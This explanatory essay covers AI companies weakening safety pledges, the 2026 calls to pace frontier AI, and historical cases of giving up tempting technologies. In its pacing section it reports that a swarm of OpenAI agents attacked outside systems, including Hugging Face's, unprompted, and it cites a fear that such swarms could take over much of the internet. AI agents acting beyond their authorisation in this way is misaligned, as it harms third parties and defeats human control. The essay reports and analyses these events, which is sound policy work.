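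## AI developers' safety promises and the call to slow down

OpenAI lost little by withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered users. An AI company could lose far more by turning down military work or stopping work on a more capable model. Between February 2025 and February 2026, three leading developers weakened promises that might have required such sacrifices, and all three cited competition as a reason.

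### Three promises that changed

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Palantir and other contractors carried on with the project, so Google's withdrawal mostly changed who did the work.

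Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote in a blog post that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. In its new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, thought the change meant the company would probably now work directly on technology that can kill people.

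OpenAI's change was more conditional. Its Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, saw the clause as a sign that competition influences OpenAI's decisions more than safety does.

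One reasonable argument for the clause is that refusing to give dangerous help protects the public less if anyone can get that help from a rival's model. But the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on its least careful rival. If each of five rivals has a 90 per cent chance of keeping comparable safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

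Anthropic had made the strictest promise. In 2023 it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Its new policy promised regular public reports on risk, and a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft of the policy and worried that without firm limits the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

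None of these companies had been driven out of business by keeping its promise. They acted on their expectation that keeping it would put them at a competitive disadvantage, which is vicarious selection. As with the Swedish railways, it is hard to tell whether a company honestly fears its rivals or wants an excuse, because it would give the same explanation in either case.

### What the Pentagon wanted from a supplier

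Anthropic did keep one promise at considerable risk to its business. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's model, Claude, was soon running on classified networks. Early in 2026 the department began insisting that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military work but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

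Anthropic refused to give way by the department's deadline of 27 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But the agreement allowed all lawful uses and relied partly on existing law to enforce those limits. After criticism, OpenAI strengthened the wording, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic.

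Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, and called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war than to Anthropic's financial losses. After the two rulings, the company was still shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies.

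If the Pentagon's account of its plans was true, it was selecting for a supplier that would leave the final decision to the military, not for autonomous weapons themselves. This still selects against restraint, because the military could later lift any limit it controls. OpenAI stepped in quickly, which also supports the argument that one company's refusal achieves little.

But the refusal didn't ruin Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the next day, and in November the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. The Pentagon was one of many customers, and some of the others seem to have liked the refusal. A company that depended on military contracts would have had much less freedom to refuse.

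### The call of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, several developers were worried enough to discuss slowing down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) noted a lull in major releases in August and compared it to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The lull was not the result of a formal agreement, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company wanted others to intervene. Two days later, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

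On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for all developers to slow the improvement of their models. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. He also pointed to a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked outside computer systems over the summer without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

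*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly Anthropic's rivals responded. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

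Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

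The second step faces a legal obstacle, because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. This protects customers from cartels, but it can also prevent companies from agreeing to be careful. Amodei wanted government support for this reason. Altman, however, thought OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He promised to match Anthropic on evaluators and backed shared standards, but Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that pacing does not mean stopping.

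Amodei would accept a slowdown no greater than American companies' lead over Chinese developers. He wrote that if the companies slowed by more than that, the Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. The leading team is in the same position in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it can only be as safe as its lead allows.

Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down once it had that assurance is in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. Public statements don't show which game the companies are in, because a company in either game gains by calling on its rivals to slow down. Giving evaluators access is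 better evidence, since a company that planned to cheat would have a reason to keep them out.

### How Washington, Beijing and the sceptics replied

David Sacks, a former White House official who still advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call to slow down was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to get rules that suit it.

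Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and had little interest in a slowdown. On 29 September he hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page accord calling for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice-president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Sacks treated the accord as a success, while Amodei called it only "a start".

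Chinese commentators mostly saw the call as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. In *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the analyst Zhang Xiaorong argued that the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University pointed out that established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than small ones. They had good reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had also supported continued limits on China's access to advanced chips in the same essay. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would hamper sound global governance of AI.

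Global Times has an interest in this argument, since Chinese developers would benefit if the Americans stopped trying to set the rules. Some American critics without that interest made a related point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's warning that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company calling for a slower pace was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

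### What had changed by early December

| What Amodei asked for in September | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators inside each company** | Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had a more limited arrangement |
| **Shared standards and a slower pace in democracies** | Six companies had signed a voluntary accord that set no limit on pace |
| **Coordination with China** | The two governments had a hotline for AI incidents, and their presidents had agreed in general terms on the need for safeguards |

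Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord created no legally binding rules. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but Congress had passed no law limiting the pace of development.

Companies kept releasing models and buying the computing power to build more. By 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had listed in *AI #195* a new flagship from Anthropic, two new models from OpenAI and two from Google. Global Times listed recent computing deals by Anthropic worth $35 billion and $45 billion, more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years, and payments to SpaceX of about $1.25 billion a month. These contracts will make slowing down harder, because Anthropic will owe the money whether or not it has a new model to sell.

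On 5 November METR, which Anthropic had given access to internal data and staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. This was a fairly good example of what outside evaluators can learn and of how competition limits what they can tell others. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, saying it could help other developers speed up.

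### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to make the model better behaved and harder to steal. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

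Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up a substantial part of such a lead, between an eighth and a quarter. But the delay looks small compared with METR's estimate. Even if all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old speed.

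The delay applied only to pretraining, so progress did not stop completely either. Commenters on the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much the delay mattered. One suspected that Anthropic might be using the time and computers to refine models it had already pretrained, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay changed, though the evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to.

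Any agreement on pace would face the same problem. Amodei compared a speed limit for AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but that precedent is less encouraging than he suggested, because the United States and the Soviet Union got round the 1972 limits by adding warheads to their missiles. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as a possible measure for coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Its advantage is that evaluators can measure it as a single number. But developers can make a model much more capable after pretraining without improving its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity alone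 might push them to compete on those later improvements instead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, whereas AI shares had fallen in the week after the September essay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that a six-week delay would make little difference to profits. But the rise does count against the idea that any public act of caution would immediately lower a company's share price.

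On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposals in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also defended competition, which they thought drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Some slowdowns would concentrate power. For example, rules that only two or three companies can satisfy might make AI safer but give those companies a great deal of control over it.

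### Keeping cryptographic findings secret

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that could help people break encryption, and reported them to the US government. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. A few days earlier, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, had joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* (2026).

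Secrecy of this kind is much easier than slowing down. A company gains little commercially by publishing an attack on encryption, and its own systems would be among the targets. Meselson's argument against germ weapons also applies, because publishing would mostly help attackers who could not have found the weakness themselves. But secrecy may help only briefly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who opposed slowing the research, warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

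### Trapped by competition, or hiding behind it

The companies may mean well but be prevented by competition from acting on it, or they may do what they want and blame their rivals. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum post about the delay, set out the case for the first reading with illustrative numbers. In the example, Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping while rivals continued would then be a mistake, even though a 20 per cent chance of disaster is appalling.

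The argument is valid, but it is also very convenient. If two companies each believe they are the safer one, both will race, even though at least one must be wrong. The argument also doesn't justify refusing a joint slowdown that would raise the chance of success above 80 per cent. A better test of the companies' sincerity is whether they accept limits that bind everyone, and what they give up before such limits exist.

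By that test, Anthropic comes out better than its critics expected in September. It has called for laws that would let the government block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. It also delayed a model before any law required it to, which was some of what Sacks had dared it to do. But it acted from a strong position, with a leading product and $81 billion in new capital. The delay fits well with its February policy, which had promised one only if Anthropic was leading and the danger was significant. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would slow down while it was behind.

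The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. Delaying a stock market listing gives up money, or at least postpones it, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Basu also cites a *New York Times* investigation that found OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models attacked other organisations' computers. Fear of falling behind may have contributed, but it is a poor excuse for ignoring a warning about the company's own security.

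Competition is least convincing as an explanation for Google's change. Google makes most of its money from advertising and could have done well without weapons work. Its executives may have believed that democracies needed their help. If so, the change was a political judgement, and they were free to decide differently, as Anthropic did a year later when it refused the Pentagon.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies soon become more interested in those practices. His evidence is anecdotal, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI did promise to match Anthropic's offer on evaluators within days, before any law required it.

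Something similar may be happening in China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of them. Within weeks, Tencent had published an 81-page report that included outside tests, Moonshot had reduced its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Alibaba had kept its most powerful model closed. Some of the pressure came from Chinese officials, who were planning new AI laws and have their own reasons to want machines under control. These steps are modest and don't slow AI development, but they weaken the claim that American caution would hand the race to rivals who take no precautions.

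## How often tempting technologies have been given up

Leaded petrol, the hydrogen bomb and missiles with multiple warheads are well known because people built them. When a government considers a weapon and then decides not to build it, little remains except files in an archive. Anyone who judges the strength of competition from famous cases will therefore tend to underestimate how common restraint is.

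### The technologies nobody remembers

Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 40 and give up 60. If people later remember nine in ten of the ones built but only one in ten of the ones given up, they will know of 36 that were built and 6 that were given up. Governments will seem to have given up one in seven, when they really gave up three in five.

Famous failures are good evidence of how competition can lead people to do harm, but to learn how often this happens, we also need to count the cases in which people held back.

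In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds that people tend to misread the cases of restraint they do hear about. They assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had been viable. This is sometimes true, but assuming it every time makes the selection argument impossible to disprove.

It is also easy to overestimate how often tempting technologies have been given up. Engineers propose far more technologies than anyone could build, so a researcher who looks for abandoned ones will find plenty, and many of them may simply have been bad ideas. Nuclear weapons are a better test because they clearly work and researchers have tried to list every country that considered them.

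### Countries that decided against the bomb

Maas counts between 31 and 38 national nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a programme, and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, so nine countries have nuclear weapons today. About 70 per cent of the 31 that explored the idea don't have them.

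Few people expected so many countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, by the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud, recounts President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. His defence secretary had just named eight that might acquire them by 1973. Of those eight, only China and Israel had done so by then. India and South Africa did so later, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

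Robichaud gives four main reasons why countries went without the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that did not acquire it. Exporters restricted sales of nuclear equipment. Countries that cheated risked sanctions or attack. Most governments also came to see acquiring the bomb as illegitimate.

Most of these reasons changed what a country stood to gain or lose by building a bomb. A country gains less from its own bomb if an ally already protects it, and loses more if it expects sanctions. Some countries also had little choice, such as Iraq, where UN inspectors destroyed a secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The record is therefore strong evidence that powerful governments can change competitors' incentives, but weaker evidence that competitors will give up an advantage. Restraint was also weakest between the strongest rivals, the United States and the Soviet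 Union, which together had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

### Why the reason for stopping matters

Maas's survey covers much more than nuclear programmes. Edward Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb, later proposed a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. Maas finds several kinds of reason for such decisions, and the table gives examples from his survey.

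| Reason for giving up | Example | Does it count against the selection argument? |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Nuclear-powered aircraft | No |
| **Doubt that it would work** | An American programme of the 1980s to build thinking machines | No |
| **Internal politics** | French hovertrains, delays to early Soviet long-range missiles | Partly |
| **Concern about harm, or about breaking a treaty** | Nuclear-powered cruise missiles | Yes, if the missile would have been useful |

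According to the selection argument, competitors adopt whatever gives them an advantage, so they should also drop an aircraft that costs too much or a computer that doesn't work. Infighting is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it shows that a government can ignore an advantage for years. But officials who block a technology to protect their own budgets would block a harmless one just as readily, and a serious threat may overcome their resistance, as the First World War did with Britain's local electricity suppliers. A case counts fully against the argument only when a competitor sees an advantage, could take it, and gives it up because of the harm it would do to others.

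Maas thinks tempting technologies have been given up in a few cases, and even those need checking. He credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam in 1972, five years before countries signed the treaty against it, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that the method was limited and unreliable. Maas also lists a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, but Japanese villagers kept their guns. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a later version of the essay, he calls the survey an early stage of his research and says many of the cases need more analysis. He is probably right that restraint is more common than people think, but a list of examples can't establish how common it is.

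Sandberg is more pessimistic about bans. He finds that they can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because hardly anyone wants it. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, like recreational drugs. Sandberg also describes bans that protected an industry more than the public. Canada prohibited margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy producers lobbied for it.

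### Three resisted temptations

The research group AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, out of concern about harms that would not directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger wrote its three case studies, published in 2023 as *Resisted Technological Temptation*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who or what blocked it |
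|---|---|---|
| **Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight** | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century, but only about $10 billion a year for a large country acting alone | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| **Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines** | Trillions of dollars, and hundreds of thousands of lives or more | Ethics review boards |
| **Nuclear power** | Billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and up to tens of thousands of lives, depending on the country | Safety rules in the United States, a government decision in Germany, referendums in Italy |

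One form of geoengineering would spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Scientists hardly published on the idea until 2006, when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. But opponents stopped both outdoor experiments that researchers attempted after 2010. Governments are reluctant to use the method without such experiments, and critics oppose the experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

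People disagree about whether this restraint is a mistake. AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies, and questions whether even research is wise. Opposition to research has weakened, at least in Britain. Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* acknowledges funding from ARIA, a government research agency, for work on how to govern the technology.

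The second case is challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for people to catch it. AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have delivered covid vaccines two months sooner. The pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, so two months' share is $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Two months' share of the deaths is about 100,000. A cruder method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines became available, gives only 20,000.

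Even a gain of two months may be too optimistic. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. If they had started in January 2020, when scientists first identified the virus, they would have been ready in September and had results in November, the same month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study estimating a gain of one to eight months.

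Human challenge trials seem fairly safe. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 187 studies with more than 10,000 participants that found 23 serious adverse events and no deaths. But the paper explains that ordinary covid trials were unusually quick because so many people were catching the virus. Challenge trials would probably help more with a rarer disease.

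### Restraint can be as blind as competition

The case studies are weaker evidence against the selection argument than the sums in the table suggest. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges that the biggest doubt is who could have captured the value. A country that cooled the planet would cool its rivals' territory too, so it would gain no advantage over them. Vaccine makers would have earned more by being first, but they all had to satisfy regulators, so none could win by ignoring the rules. AI Impacts also chose the cases because they looked promising, so the cases can't show how often people resist tempting technologies.

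These cases suggest that holding back a technology isn't necessarily wise. An ethics board will be blamed if someone dies in a trial it approved, but if it delays a vaccine, it will rarely hear from the families of people the vaccine might have saved. Regulators in this position have a strong incentive to block anything that could go wrong, however much good it might do, just as competitors have an incentive to adopt anything that helps them win.

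A mistaken ban can also seem justified later. Technologies usually get cheaper and safer as people build more of them, so banning one keeps it expensive and unproven, the same problems that made people doubt it.

### Was giving up nuclear power a mistake?

Nuclear power is the easiest of the three cases to judge because different countries made different choices. AI Impacts uses estimates that coal kills about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Gas kills about 3, and nuclear power kills 0.03, including deaths from accidents. Nuclear plants also emit very little carbon dioxide and can run day and night.

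Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and shut the last ones in April 2023. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing about half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion a year. Losses of this size did not put Germany at risk of being defeated by its rivals, which helps explain how it could keep to the decision.

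The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones. Those it started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those it started in the 1960s, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. AI Impacts estimates that better rules could make nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Moving a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. But this would mean replacing all coal power, since coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022. Replacing gas instead would save about 2,000 lives and very little money.

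The best argument against building new reactors is their cost. The financial firm Lazard estimated in 2020 that electricity from a new American reactor cost $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, compared with $29 to $42 from a large solar farm. The solar figure leaves out the cost of supplying power at night. Supporters reply that regulation caused much of the expense, and that South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. In *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, Heinberg (2026) rejects the industry's hope that smaller designs will solve the problem.

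Safety rules may also be part of the reason nuclear power has killed so few people, so its record is not a good argument for scrapping them. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, oppose attempts to loosen the rules so that reactors can power AI. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for a very long time, although there is little of it. Critics also worry that nuclear power helps countries build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that it seldom does, but largely because governments feared it would and took steps to prevent it.

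Closing a working reactor is much harder to defend than declining to build a new one. Lazard estimated that running an existing American nuclear plant costs about $29 per megawatt-hour, as cheap as new solar power. Germany was still burning coal when it closed its reactors. Whether rich countries should build new reactors now depends mostly on whether they can build them as cheaply as South Korea does.

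### Developing the protection first

Governments may have options besides accepting or refusing a dangerous technology. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

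Bostrom also suggested that, unless technological progress stops, people will eventually acquire every important technological capability. If that is roughly true, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the delay is valuable if protection arrives first. Sandberg's example is encryption that can resist quantum computers, which researchers began developing before anyone had a quantum computer that could break older encryption. Other protective technologies replace the dangerous one, as solar power can replace coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number sold, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent.

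This approach also needs less agreement than a ban. If ten governments each have an independent 10 per cent chance of funding a technology, the chance that at least one of them does is 65 per cent. A ban on a dangerous technology fails if even one of the ten builds it, whereas a vaccine needs only one government to fund it.

Slowing the dangerous technology can still help. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a harmful technology that people can make safe over time, but less easily once it is in wide use. If safety work has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year while use is limited, and a 2 per cent chance once use is widespread, the chance of success within five years is 41 per cent with limited use and 10 per cent with widespread use.

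The main objection is that people often can't tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design stealth aircraft. A purely defensive technology can also provoke a dangerous response. Soviet missile defences, for example, gave the United States a reason to put several warheads on each missile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and calls this doubtful.

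Sandberg accepts that such predictions are often wrong, but thinks they are easier when a technology acts directly on one problem. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA mainly stops people from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. But the screening companies need to know which sequences are dangerous, and a list of those would also be useful to an attacker.
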